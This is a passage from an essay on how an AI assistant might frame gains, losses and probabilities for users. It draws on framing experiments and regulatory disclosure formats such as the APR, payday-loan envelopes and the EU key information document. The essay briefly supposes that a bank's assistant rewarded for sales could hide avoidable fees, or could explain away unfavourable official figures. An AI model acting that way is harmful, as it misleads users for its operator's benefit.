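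Asking users which format they like is a poor way to choose a default. *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects*, a pilot trial of six ways to present the benefits of statins, found that 51% of people liked the relative risk reduction best. A relative risk reduction, such as "20% fewer heart attacks", doesn't show how common heart attacks were to begin with. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) summarises a study in which relative figures made a treatment look most beneficial and absolute survival rates made it look least beneficial. The format people like best is therefore probably also one of those that make a treatment look most beneficial.

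*Making the "Right" Health Care Decisions*, an editorial on two trials of this kind, judges a format by whether it helps people make choices that fit their own values. This is a better standard, but it requires a measure of those values that the wording has not influenced.

### Final balances and changes from today

Final balances can be stated without a reference point. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with imaginary bonuses of 1,000 or 2,000, listing the final sums would have made the two problems identical, so the wording could not have caused a difference in people's choices. Everyone with the same options also gets the same sentence, so a reviewer can check the wording quickly.

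This frame can hide a loss the person will feel. Someone could accept the gamble without noticing that $46,000 is less than they already have. Few people have a balance as round as $50,000, so the subtraction is usually harder than in this example. The frame is also not completely neutral, because the assistant has to mention either the $60,000 or the $46,000 first. *How Do Physicians Frame Medical Information in Talks With Their Patients?* compared doctors' statements with the bare content they conveyed and found none that matched it exactly.

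Measuring from current holdings makes the possible loss obvious. It also suits people who already use the status quo as their reference point, about 30% of participants in Baillon and colleagues' experiment. But this frame brings loss aversion into the comparison, which favours the safe option for someone with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2. The assistant also needs to know what the person has. If the user has another $400,000 elsewhere, a $4,000 loss is 8% of this account but less than 1% of their savings.

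Stating both the final amounts and the changes works better than stating either alone: "The safe option leaves you with $52,000, which is $2,000 more than you have now. The gamble gives you an even chance of ending up with $60,000, which is $10,000 more than you have now, or $46,000, which is $4,000 less." Users have to notice the possible $4,000 loss before they can decide whether to disregard it. This is a reason to mention the loss even though a designer who regards loss aversion as a mistake may object that doing so encourages caution.

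### Distance from a goal

If the deposit on a flat is $58,000, the safe option can't cover it and the gamble has an even chance of covering it. The user needs to know this, and would have to work it out from a list of balances.

For someone with a linear value function and λ = 2, a goal of $58,000 favours the gamble and a goal of $51,000 favours the safe option, so a passing remark about a goal could decide the choice. This frame can also make a trivial shortfall sound like failure. Someone with a goal of $53,000 would be told that the safe option leaves them "$1,000 short", even if they could easily save that much in a couple of months.

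An assistant can find out how firm the goal is by asking the user what would happen if they fell slightly short. The goal marks a real difference between the outcomes if the user would lose the flat with $57,000, but not if they would borrow the other $1,000 from a relative. Even a firm goal is better presented alongside the balances than in place of them, because the user may later find a cheaper flat.

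No published experiment seems to compare showing an assistant's users their distance from a goal with showing them final balances, so the arguments for either frame are based mainly on theory and arithmetic. Dual framing has more direct evidence.

### Experiments on dual framing

Dual framing means stating both sides of an outcome, so people don't have to work out one from the other. But the assistant still has to put one side first, and the experiments had conflicting results on how much the order matters.

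Gamliel and Kreiner (2013), in *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, asked 155 people at an Israeli train station how likely they would be to recommend a driving instructor. Some read only that 85% of the instructor's students pass their test the first time, and others read only that 15% fail. The rest read both figures, in one order or the other. Putting the pass rate first affected the ratings almost as much as leaving out the failure rate.

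Kreiner and Gamliel (2015), in *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, found a much larger benefit from stating both sides. They recruited 400 people online, who read or heard descriptions of ground beef and a basketball player. People given only the positive side gave much higher ratings than people given only the negative side, but the difference nearly disappeared when both sides were stated. The table gives the size of the framing effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large.

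| Description | Effect with one side stated | Effect with both sides stated |
|---|---|---|
| Driving instructor, in writing | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Beef and basketball, in writing | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Beef and basketball, in audio | 1.18 | 0.09 |

The studies conflict less than they appear to. With around 40 to 55 people per group, each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.4 to 0.5. A precision-weighted average of the three rows gives an effect of about 0.9 when only one side is stated and 0.24 when both are. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from about zero to just under 0.5. Stating both sides in words therefore probably removes most of the effect, but the order in which they appear may still have a small or even medium effect.

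A chart may help reduce framing bias. In another of their experiments, Gamliel and Kreiner told 149 people only that some of the instructor's students pass and some fail, and showed the proportions in a pie chart. The effect was 0.36 when the chart highlighted only one outcome and −0.25, slightly in favour of the version that mentioned failures first, when it coloured both. Neither effect was statistically significant, and Gamliel and Kreiner conclude that presenting both outcomes in the words and the chart eliminates the bias. However, each group had fewer than 40 people, and the interval for the second effect runs from about −0.7 to 0.2, so the experiment does not rule out a small effect in the usual direction.

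All these people rated a single thing, and choices between a safe option and a gamble may work differently. When Kühberger completed the description of the safe programme in the disease problem, the framing effect disappeared. But a complete description doesn't always lead to choices midway between those made under the two one-sided frames. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* reports an experiment in which people chose between treatments including surgery, which had a greater immediate risk but better long-term survival. People who saw both survival and mortality figures leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only survival figures. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, similarly reports that people found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable under negative framing than under positive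 or mixed framing.

In *Designing Human-AI Systems* (Sánchez Olszewski, 2024), 750 people acted as recruiters and decided which candidates to interview with the help of an AI tool. The tool gave each candidate's probability of success, probability of failure, or both in a table. The framing had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the tool. But fewer than half of them passed both attention checks, and agreement is an insensitive measure of framing. If the success wording made people invite more candidates, they would agree with the tool more often about strong candidates and less often about weak ones, and these changes would partly cancel out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against showing both probabilities.

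Sánchez Olszewski randomized which column came first in the two-sided table. An assistant could also randomize the order of its sentences. This wouldn't remove the effect of order for any individual, but it would prevent the assistant from pushing all its users in the same direction, and it would let the designer measure the effect. When comparing similar items, however, the assistant should use the same order for each. If it described one fund by its good years first and another by its bad years first, the order could favour one of them.

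### Frequencies, absolute amounts and icon arrays

Absolute amounts are a better default than relative terms, as the savings case shows. The gamble's best result can be accurately described as a gain five times as large as the safe option's or as a final balance about 15% higher, and the first description makes the difference sound much larger. "$60,000 instead of $52,000" lets the user see the difference without choosing a base for the percentage.

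Many researchers recommend presenting probabilities as natural frequencies, which are counts such as "70 people in 1,000". *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) suggests that natural frequencies are probably the best way to present the effects of statins. *Creating a Conversation*, which describes the design of a decision aid about statins, adds that the counts should share a denominator. For example, "25 in 1,000" and "40 in 1,000" are easier to compare than "1 in 40" and "1 in 25".

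Presenting outcomes as counts doesn't by itself remove framing effects. *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial, publicised by a Norwegian television programme, that asked 1,528 people to imagine they had high blood pressure. About 70 in 1,000 people in that position would develop cardiovascular disease within 10 years, and medication would reduce the number by a fifth, to 56. Among people who read how many would get the disease, 66.4% chose medication, compared with 55.9% of those who read how many would escape it. The difference was 10.5 percentage points (95% interval about 3.5 to 17.5). A fall from 70 to 56 looks more impressive than a rise from 930 to 944, although both are a change of 14 people in 1,000.

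A sequence of counts can also mislead people about the total. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) examined a problem in which people choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. In the mortality version, 10 of 100 surgical patients die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. Some readers added these numbers and got 108 deaths among 100 patients.

Macchi and Zulato rewrote the sequence as 10 deaths, then 22 more, then 34 more. With the original wording, 64.4% of students chose surgery in the survival version and 22.2% in the mortality version. With the new wording, the shares were 73.3% and 71.1%. With only 45 people in each group, the remaining gap could be as large as about 20 points, but the gap clearly shrank. In another experiment that used only the mortality version, about half the participants thought the original numbers were wrong,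 compared with 11% for the new ones.

An assistant that describes an investment's possible losses over several years can easily repeat this mistake. If it tells a user that a fund could be "$2,000 down after one year and $4,000 down after three", the user may think the total loss could be $6,000. It would be clearer to say "$2,000 down after one year and a further $2,000 down by the third".

An icon array shows frequencies as a grid of symbols, one per person, with a different colour for those affected. *Creating a Conversation* used faces as the symbols, partly because they show both how many people have a heart attack and how many don't. Gamliel and Kreiner review earlier work in which icon arrays and other graphs reduced framing effects to varying degrees, with more benefit for people less comfortable with numbers. The graphs didn't eliminate the effects, possibly because the accompanying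 text still named only one outcome.

The outcomes shown in the array can also affect people's preferences. The systematic review of communication with cancer patients describes an experiment in which people who saw only survival in the array were less likely to prefer combined therapy to hormonal therapy alone than people who saw survival, mortality and the causes of death. Graphs can also produce framing effects of their own, as Kreiner and Gamliel note in *Are highly numerate individuals invulnerable to attribute framing bias?* When they gave people a pie chart that highlighted only the outcome named in the text, the framing effect was 0.94, slightly less than the 1.08 they found with words alone.

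In the savings case, an array would add little because the odds are even. It would be more useful for a 3% chance of losing half the money. The assistant also has to be careful about what the symbols represent. "Of 100 people who take this gamble, 50 will end up with $46,000" is reasonable if each person's outcome is independent. If all 100 hold the same share, they will gain or lose together, so "if you faced 100 choices like this one" is more accurate.

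### How much to add

More complete descriptions are usually longer, and some users will stop reading or miss the important figure. None of these experiments isolates the effect of length on understanding. In Macchi and Zulato's problem, the difficulty came from how the numbers related to each other, not from how many there were. In the study that I.M. Matters summarises, people decided most accurately when shown absolute survival, absolute mortality and relative reduction together.

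Some evidence also suggests that wording matters less when people have other information. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* had 91 students read summaries of medical research with positive or negative wording, and found no difference in how effective they thought the treatments were. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions*, Siminoff and Fetting studied 100 breast cancer patients and their doctors and found no significant association between the framing and the treatment chosen. But the first study was small, and the doctors in the second tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, which left little variation in framing to compare.

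Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, also tested 198 students, who could open up to four cards of information before each of four risky choices. After opening no cards or one, the students chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. After two or more cards, there was no clear difference. This doesn't establish that the information helped, because the students decided how many cards to open and always saw the gain scenarios first.

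Chandramouli and Gernand also point out that most of their cards counted against the risky option. An assistant that adds background can bias a choice in the same way, even if every sentence is two-sided. A reasonable limit is to give the amounts and probabilities in two or three sentences, then offer details about fees, timing or tax for both options.

### Asking first

An assistant can avoid choosing a comparison point for the user by asking for one before describing the options. This makes most sense when the assistant knows nothing about the person's balance or plans.

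*The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* provides the closest evidence. It reports that questions drawing attention to the other side of a description eliminated the framing effect, while unrelated questions reduced it only moderately. The study didn't ask participants for a reference point, so it supports asking something like "How often does this fund do worse than its benchmark?" more than asking about hopes or goals.

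The result also helps explain how asking can give users a new reference point, since a question that can direct attention away from one frame can direct it towards another. The assistant can reduce this risk by leaving figures out of the question, accepting that the user may have no answer, and using any answer in addition to the balances. If the user gives a number hesitantly, the assistant should leave that number out.

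### Showing several frames

The assistant can also describe the options in two or more ways and ask whether the user's choice stays the same. If it does, the user has some reason to think the wording isn't responsible for the choice. A change would show the user that the choice depends on the wording, which they couldn't have learned from a single description.

Carling and colleagues came closest to testing this. After people first decided whether to take blood pressure medication, the researchers gave them all three versions of the figures, along with detailed information about the condition, and asked them to decide again. The share choosing medication fell from 66.6% to 46.9%, and 26.4% of people changed their minds. Because people received the extra information and the extra frames together, the trial can't separate the two effects.

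The first description may also have had a lasting influence. Among people first shown the number who get the disease, 45.8% chose medication the second time, compared with 39.7% of those first shown the number who escape it. The gap narrowed from 10.5 points to 6.1, with an interval from about −1 to 13. Showing several frames may therefore be a partial remedy at best, and the assistant should vary which one comes first.

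People may also repeat their earlier answer just to appear consistent, so a choice that stays the same is weaker evidence than one that changes. When a choice changes, the assistant should describe the change without calling it an error: "You preferred the safe option when I counted from $50,000 and the gamble when I counted from $60,000. Does either of those amounts matter to you?" If the user has no answer, the assistant can apply one of the rules for deciding which choice to respect or leave the decision open.

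The main drawback of this approach is the time it takes. Few people want to read three descriptions of a $20 choice, so the approach suits decisions that are large or hard to reverse.

### A decision procedure

Proposals for AI tools cover only parts of this problem. Sánchez Olszewski suggests showing both frames or using the same frame for every candidate. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) propose putting probabilities into a standard form ("probability canonicalization"), but they aim to make the model's advice more consistent rather than to protect the reader. Even the "neutral" wording in their benchmark gives only the chance of the favourable outcome. No proposal seems to deal with reference points for gambles like the savings case.

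The defaults below are therefore partly a matter of judgement. If a regulator requires a particular format, that format takes priority.

| Situation | Default | When to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows the current balance | Final balances, each with the change from today | If it knows only part of the user's money, it gives the balances and names the account they refer to |
| The user has stated a goal | The same, plus a sentence on which outcomes reach the goal | If falling slightly short would make little difference, it leaves the goal out |
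| The assistant knows neither the balance nor the goal | An open question first, then final balances | If the user has no comparison point, it gives the balances alone |
| An option can succeed or fail | Both counts out of the same total, with a chart of both if there is a screen | In a spoken answer, it gives the two counts without the chart |
| The user is comparing similar items | The same format and order for every item | If the user asks for another format, it changes every item |
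| The choice is large or irreversible, or the assistant will act on it | The default for that situation, then a second frame and a question about whether the choice holds | If the user declines the second frame, it does not insist |

The assistant should randomize the order of options and outcomes once per decision and keep that order if the user asks again. When comparing similar items, it should use the same order for all of them.

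Users can always ask for a different frame. If someone asks only how much they could gain, the assistant should answer that first and then mention the possible $4,000 loss. The assistant should not depart from the default just because the company that runs it tells it to, particularly if the company earns more from one option.

The assistant should keep a short record of each of these decisions so that others can check them. The example is for a user who has $50,000 and needs $58,000 for a deposit.

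| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Options and source | $52,000 for certain, or a 50% chance each of $60,000 and $46,000; provider's quotation |
| Default used | Final balances with the change from today |
| Comparison points and source | $50,000 from the account; $58,000 from the user's message |
| Order | Safe option first, higher outcome first; chosen at random |
| Additions or departures, with reasons | A sentence about the goal, because the user would lose the flat with less |
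| Second frame | Counted from the guaranteed $46,000 |
| User's choices | Safe option, then the gamble; the assistant took no action |
| Text | The exact wording, with the version of the model and its instructions |

A reviewer can use such a record to recalculate every amount and confirm that each comparison point came from the user or the account. The reviewer can also look for patterns that no single conversation would reveal, such as an assistant that adds a goal mostly when the goal favours the gamble. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that people don't review the vast number of conversations between users and generative AI. If the main items are in fixed fields, a program could check all the records and pass the unusual ones to a person. The records contain financial details, so the designer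 should limit who can read them and how long the company keeps them.

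## What standardized disclosure formats teach

Regulators have to choose default frames too. For loans, medicines and investments, they often prescribe which figures a seller must show, in what unit and sometimes in what type size. An assistant that describes these products may have to follow the same rules. Its designer can also learn from these rules, because researchers have measured how several of the required formats affect what people understand and choose.

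### The annual percentage rate

Before 1969, an American lender who charged $60 for a one-year loan of $1,000 could advertise a rate of 6%, even if the borrower had to repay in 12 monthly instalments. Because that borrower owes only about half the loan on average, the yearly rate is about 10.9%. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 made lenders state this second figure, the annual percentage rate (APR), which combines interest with certain fees. A 1988 law added a standard table for credit-card offers, often called the Schumer box. The table lists the interest rates and main fees under set headings, with the rate for purchases in large type.

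Thomas Durkin of the Federal Reserve reported in 2000 that the share of cardholders who knew roughly what rate they paid had risen from about a quarter before the act to more than four-fifths. Other changes over those three decades may have contributed, but much of the rise came within about a year of the act taking effect.

The APR works less well for small, short loans. A payday lender typically charges $15 for every $100 borrowed until the next payday. The APR is 391% if payday is two weeks away and 183% if it is 30 days away, although the borrower pays the same $15. A bank that charges $35 when a customer overdraws by $100 for two weeks is charging the equivalent of more than 900% a year, but the rule usually doesn't require it to show an APR. Someone who compares only the displayed rates could therefore choose the more expensive option.

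Sellers also have a reason to move charges out of the figure customers compare. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the average late fee on credit cards had risen from about $13 in 1995 to about $34 in 2005. The prominence of the interest rate may have contributed to the increase, as may a 1996 Supreme Court ruling that freed many card issuers from state limits on late fees.

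A required figure can also become a reference point. Since 2010, US card statements have had to show how long it takes to clear the balance with minimum payments, and usually also the monthly payment that would clear it in 36 months. In experiments published in 2015, Hal Hershfield and Neal Roese found that people who saw both figures tended to plan smaller payments than people who saw only the minimum-payment warning, apparently because they took the 36-month figure as a recommendation. When Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied real accounts, however, they found that the share of cardholders paying the 36-month amount rose by less than one percentage point and that total payments did not detectably change. They estimated that the same law's limits on fees saved cardholders about $12 billion a year.

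### Payday loans in dollars

Payday borrowers see the fee on the wall of the shop and the APR on the forms they sign. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) tested whether presenting the cost differently would reduce borrowing. In 2008, staff at 77 shops in 11 US states handed over the cash in specially printed envelopes or, for a control group, the company's usual one. Each shop used different envelopes on different days, in a random order. The table gives the average reduction in borrowing in each later pay period, relative to the $235 borrowed on average in the control group.

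| Envelope | What it showed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| APR | 443% for a payday loan, against 16% for a credit card, 18% for a car loan and 10% for a subprime mortgage | $38 |
| Dollars | The cost of owing $300: $45 for two weeks, rising to $270 for three months, against $2.50 rising to $15 on a credit card | $55 |
| Refinancing | How many times people typically renew a payday loan before repaying it | $28 |

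The dollar envelope also lowered the chance of borrowing in a given pay period by 5.9 percentage points, from 54.2%, over about four months. It was the only envelope with a statistically significant effect on that measure in every model.

This is encouraging evidence for stating costs in money, but it doesn't establish that dollars work better than percentages. The envelopes' effects on the chance of borrowing did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Bertrand and Morse also designed each envelope to combine several ideas. The dollar envelope changed the unit, added up the fees over time and compared them with another product, so any of these could have produced the effect. The two envelopes also used different prices. The APR envelope's 443% rate corresponds to a fee of $17 per $100 for two weeks, while the dollar envelope assumed $15. A payday loan looked about 28 times as expensive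 as a credit card on the APR envelope and 18 times on the dollar one. The dollar envelope had the larger estimated effect even though its comparison was milder.

A phone survey of 185 of the borrowers suggests why adding up the fees may matter. Most people who estimated the cost of borrowing $300 for three months gave the fee for a single pay period. About half the respondents said they didn't know the APR, and many of the others stated the fee as the APR, such as 17% for a charge of $17 per $100.

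The results also have limits. Only 1,441 of the 6,538 borrowers whom staff asked agreed to take part. Some may have gone to other lenders, although the dollar envelope's effect was as large where there were few competitors. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out that the envelopes made no difference to people who borrowed a large share of their income, perhaps because they could not afford to stop renewing. Borrowers also received the information with the cash, too late to affect that loan. An assistant can give the same figures before the user commits to a loan.

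### Pension fees in pesos

In the mid-2000s, Mexican pension funds took an average of 24% of workers' contributions in up-front fees. The funds quoted these fees as a share of salary. Contributions were 6.5% of salary, so the quoted fee was about 1.6%, which sounds much smaller. In an experiment reported in 2008, Justine Hastings and Lydia Tejeda-Ashton showed Mexican workers the funds' fees either as percentages or in pesos. Workers with little financial knowledge paid more attention to fees when they saw them in pesos. The unit mattered less to workers who could convert the fees themselves.

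Mexico's regulator had also tried an index that combined each fund's up-front and yearly fees. Workers responded to the index, but fund managers could improve their score by cutting one fee and raising the other. The best mix of fees depends on a worker's salary and existing balance, so a fund with a better score could cost some workers more.

A whole page can also make prices easier to compare. In *Information Disclosure and Demand Elasticity of Financial Products*, Giné, Martínez Cuellar and Mazer had about 1,700 people in Mexico and Peru choose among loans and savings accounts. A 1% rise in a loan's price reduced demand for it by about 1% when people saw the banks' own brochures, and by about 3.2% when they saw a simplified statement of key facts. The format made about three times as much difference as financial literacy, and it helped the least financially literate people most. The effect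 was smaller for savings accounts. This was a laboratory experiment, so it shows how people choose when they are handed the statement.

In *Financial (Dis-)Information*, trained auditors posed as customers at Mexican financial institutions. Staff volunteered little about avoidable fees, especially to auditors who seemed to know little about the market, and almost never offered the cheapest product. A bank's AI assistant could behave the same way if the bank rewards it for sales.

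### The drug facts box

The doctors Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed the drug facts box, a one-page table for medicines. It shows side by side how many people in clinical trials benefited and how many had each side effect with the drug and with a placebo or another drug.

In 2009 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomized trials of the drug facts box, a table of a drug's benefits and side effects. Participants saw real drug advertisements with either the usual page of small print or the box in its place. In the first trial, two heartburn drugs had similar side effects, but one was much more effective. Asked to imagine that they had heartburn and could choose either drug, 68% of people with the box chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of those without it. In the second trial, 72% of people with the box could say how much a statin lowered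 the risk of illness, compared with 9% of those without it. Of those without it, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

These large improvements suggest that the problem in the control groups was the information rather than the readers. But the researchers chose heartburn drugs for which the figures favoured one option. When a drug is more effective but also has worse side effects, the box can improve understanding without determining which choice is right. Someone also has to decide which benefits and harms to include in the box.

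The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not make the box compulsory. In 2023 it issued guidance for companies that put figures in advertisements to consumers. The guidance recommends giving absolute frequencies or percentages, such as 12 people in 100, including whenever a company states a relative reduction. It also recommends reporting the comparison group's results, keeping the denominator the same and preferring whole numbers. This is good advice for an assistant, but it isn't binding, and companies can still describe a drug's benefits without figures.

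### The EU key information document

Since 2018, firms that sell certain investments to the public in the EU have had to provide a key information document (KID) of no more than three pages. The headings and their order are the same for every product. Each document includes a risk score from 1 to 7, the costs, and the amounts an investor might get back in stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios.

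Investors can compare products this way only if everyone calculates the figures alike, so the rules also prescribed the formulas. For most funds, the original formula projected the previous five years' returns forward. Share prices had risen strongly over the five years to 2018, so the scenarios were often far too optimistic. Suppose a fund had returned about 12% a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The unfavourable scenario, which results should fall below only one time in ten, would then show €10,000 growing to more than €13,000 after five years. Only the stress scenario, which used another method, would normally show a loss. After a crash, the formula would have been too pessimistic.

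A cautious firm could not replace a prescribed figure with a lower one. In 2018, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told firms that they could add an explanation if they thought a scenario was misleading, but they still had to show the figures. The transaction cost figures could also mislead, because the prescribed calculation compared the price of each trade with the market price when the order was placed. Favorable price movements could therefore make a fund's trading costs appear to be zero or even negative.

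The EU changed the formulas from 2023. Most funds now use at least ten years of history and report the worst, middle and best results over periods as long as the recommended holding period. A recent boom therefore affects the scenarios less, but they still depend on the past. The UK, which had kept the document after leaving the EU, replaced the numerical scenarios with a written description in 2022.

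In December 2026, both regimes are about to change again. The European Parliament approved amendments to the KID on 12 November by 311 votes to 261, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, had not adopted them by the end of November. William Fry expects most of the changes to apply from mid-2029 (*Parliament Rejects RIS Directive, Backs PRIIPs Amendment*, 2026). The 2023 format applies until then. The amendments would keep the three-page limit but add a summary called "Product at a Glance", and let firms put the remaining details in further layers of an electronic document. Regulators would also write new rules on performance, possibly combining scenarios with past results.

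The UK has gone further by replacing the document with a new product summary, which firms have been able to use since 6 April 2026 and must use by 8 June 2027 under the FCA's *PS25/20* (2025). The FCA prescribes how to calculate costs, the risk and return measure and past performance, but leaves most of the design to firms. Another law firm, Burness Paull, notes in *The CCI regime five strategic questions every firm should be asking* that this ends the three-page template and makes a single ongoing charges figure the main measure of cost. Firms therefore regain some of the choice of frame that the template took away, and the UK relies on them to present the required figures fairly.

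### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails and that better design cannot fix it. Most people dislike making unfamiliar decisions and skip the documents meant to help them. Even someone who wanted to read every disclosure would face far too many, however short each one was. Simplifying a document doesn't simplify the choice it describes, so a version short enough to read leaves out things that matter. Lawmakers keep adding requirements anyway, because disclosure costs them little and offends few people. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think people mostly want advice rather than data.

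There is good evidence that people don't read standard terms. Yannis Bakos and colleagues tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Concern about overloading consumers influences lawmakers. When the European Parliament rejected a directive on investor protection in November 2026, René Repasi, who leads Germany's Social Democrats there, said the directive would have overloaded consumers with details about costs and products (dpa-AFX, *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*).

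Richard Craswell replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2013, pointing out that some disclosures are meant to help customers understand what is already on sale, while others are meant to make sellers improve it. A disclosure of the second kind can succeed even if many customers understand it poorly, as long as enough of them respond to give sellers a reason to change. Mexico's fee index shows that sellers do respond, although they did so partly by improving their scores rather than their products.

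The experiments also count against the claim that disclosure generally fails. A licence agreement is a long document that nobody designed for comparison, whereas the drug facts box and the dollar envelope give a few figures next to an alternative. Ben-Shahar and Schneider can fairly answer that a trial pays people to read, but the payday envelopes worked in ordinary shops, on people who had come to collect cash. Their effect was modest, since most of the borrowing continued. Bertrand and Morse (2017), in a summary of the study for a trial registry, note that better disclosure costs little but don't claim it would be enough. For a designer, the stronger lesson of the criticism is that each new required figure competes for attention with the ones already there.

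### What an assistant can adopt

An assistant partly avoids the problem of people not reading disclosures, since users have usually asked the question it is answering. It can also explain a figure that someone doesn't understand, and its answers are closer to the advice that Ben-Shahar and Schneider say people want. But it lacks some of the advantages of a fixed page.

| Feature of the format | Can an assistant adopt it? |
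|---|---|
| A set list of facts, such as the total cost and the worst result | Yes, if a program checks that every answer contains them |
| The same unit and time span for every option | Yes, including for products that the official rule leaves out, such as overdrafts |
| Costs in money | Yes, and it can use the person's own loan or balance instead of a standard example |
| Results for a comparison group | Yes, if it has a reliable source for them |
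| Identical wording for every customer | Only by inserting a fixed block of text |
| Figures that are comparable between companies | Only if other companies calculate them in the same way |
| A text that a regulator can inspect in advance | Only for the fixed block, since the rest of the answer is new each time |

The best arrangement is probably a short block of fixed disclosures within the conversation. For a fund, ordinary software would fill in the official charges, risk score and performance figures, and the language model could not alter them. The assistant would then convert the charges into dollars for the amount the user is investing. For example, 1% a year on $50,000 is $500 in the first year, and about $4,800 over ten years if the investments neither rise nor fall. It should also give the official percentage, so that the user can check it against the provider's document.

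An assistant can also correct for a frame that the standard has fixed. If a scenario rests on an unusually good period, the assistant should say so next to the figure. It should also mention charges that the headline number excludes, particularly when they differ between the options. But a company's assistant could use such comments to explain away an unfavourable official figure, so reviewers should check whether it makes them equally often about the company's own products and its competitors'.

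The fixed block needs reliable data, and a model that reads figures from a PDF may copy one from the wrong row. The amended EU rules would help because, according to William Fry, firms would have to submit the KID's contents in machine-readable form to a central European database. Until then, the assistant should link to the provider's document and show its date.

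## Giving forecasts that also set expectations

People often read an investment's performance figures as forecasts. Someone who reads that $50,000 could become $60,000 learns something about the investment's odds, which should influence their decision. But they may also start counting on the $60,000, which can make $52,000 feel like a shortfall even if their view of the odds hasn't changed.

### Expectations that support themselves

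In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, with a gain-loss weight (η) of 1 and a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2, each dollar above what a person recently expected adds 1 unit of utility, on top of the value of the money itself, and each dollar below subtracts 2.

Suppose someone in the savings case expects to take the safe option. The $52,000 is then worth 52, with no gain or loss. The gamble averages 53, but its even chance of being 8 above expectations or 6 below adds 4 and subtracts 6, so it is worth 51. Now suppose the person expects to gamble, and so compares each outcome with an even chance of 60 or 46. Falling short of 60 subtracts 8 from the value of the safe option and beating 46 adds 3, so it is worth 47. The gamble is worth 49.5, as it was for someone who committed to it long in advance.

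| What the person expects | Value of safe option | Value of gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| To take the safe option | 52 | 51 | Safe |
| To gamble | 47 | 49.5 | Gamble |
| To do either, with equal probability | 49.5 | 50.25 | Gamble |
| To have $53,000, the gamble's average | 50 | 49.5 | Safe |
| To have $60,000, the gamble's best result | 36 | 39 | Gamble |

The person takes whichever option they expect to take, so an assistant that remarks "people in your position usually gamble" could change the choice without changing the person's view of the odds. The remark wouldn't have to be very convincing. If the person thinks they will gamble with probability q, the safe option is worth 52 − 5q and the gamble 51 − 1.5q, so the gamble is worth more once q is above about 29%.

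Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicts that the person will choose the safe plan, which scores 52 against 49.5 for the gamble. An assistant that leads the person to expect to gamble before they have made a plan could lead them to choose the gamble, which scores worse even though it would leave them with $1,000 more on average.

These results hold only for a fairly loss-averse person. If λ in this model is below about 1.67, the person prefers the gamble under every expectation in the table.

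### When advice becomes the reference point

Advice can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a judge or doctor who knows something about a case, receives an algorithm's recommendation and then chooses a safe or a risky action. Suppose the loss is 1 if the person plays safe when the risky action would have turned out well, and 3 if they take the risky action and it turns out badly. They should then take the risky action if the chance of a bad outcome is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%.

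McLaughlin and Spiess add a further cost for making a mistake against the algorithm's advice. A doctor who skips a test that the algorithm recommended may face a lawsuit if the patient turns out to be ill, or may simply feel worse about it. If this cost is 1, the highest risk the person will accept changes:

- After safe advice, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 1), or 20%.
- After risky advice, it is (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1 + 3), or 40%.

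A doctor who still puts the risk at 30% after hearing the advice would therefore choose the safe option without the added penalty, but the risky one if the algorithm had recommended it. Advice usually also changes people's estimate of the risk, as it should if the algorithm has information they lack. The calculation holds that estimate fixed to show the effect on preferences.

Loss aversion alone can produce the added cost. If people measure each result against what the recommended action would have given them, the added cost of an error is λ − 1 times its ordinary cost. In the savings case, playing safe costs $8,000 if the gamble would have won, and gambling costs $6,000 if it loses. Someone who cares only about the money would gamble if the chance of losing was at most 57%. For someone with λ = 2, that limit falls to 40% after safe advice and rises to 73% after risky advice. The actual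 chance is 50%, so they would follow whichever advice the assistant gave.

McLaughlin and Spiess regard this as a loss, because people who defer to the advice stop using their own knowledge. They prove that in some situations any recommendation is worse than none. One remedy is to give the distorting recommendation less often. Another is to have the algorithm output "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain, so that the person decides from their own knowledge.

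They extend the argument to risk scores, which people may read as advice. Withholding a score always loses information, but a score close to the cut-off helps little with the decision and can still push people towards one action. In one of their examples, the true risk is the average of two random numbers between 0 and 1. Only the person sees the first number, and only the algorithm sees the second. If either type of error counts as a loss of 1, and an error made against safe advice adds another 1, then withholding the fifth of scores between 45% and 55% removes about a third of the loss from excessive deference.

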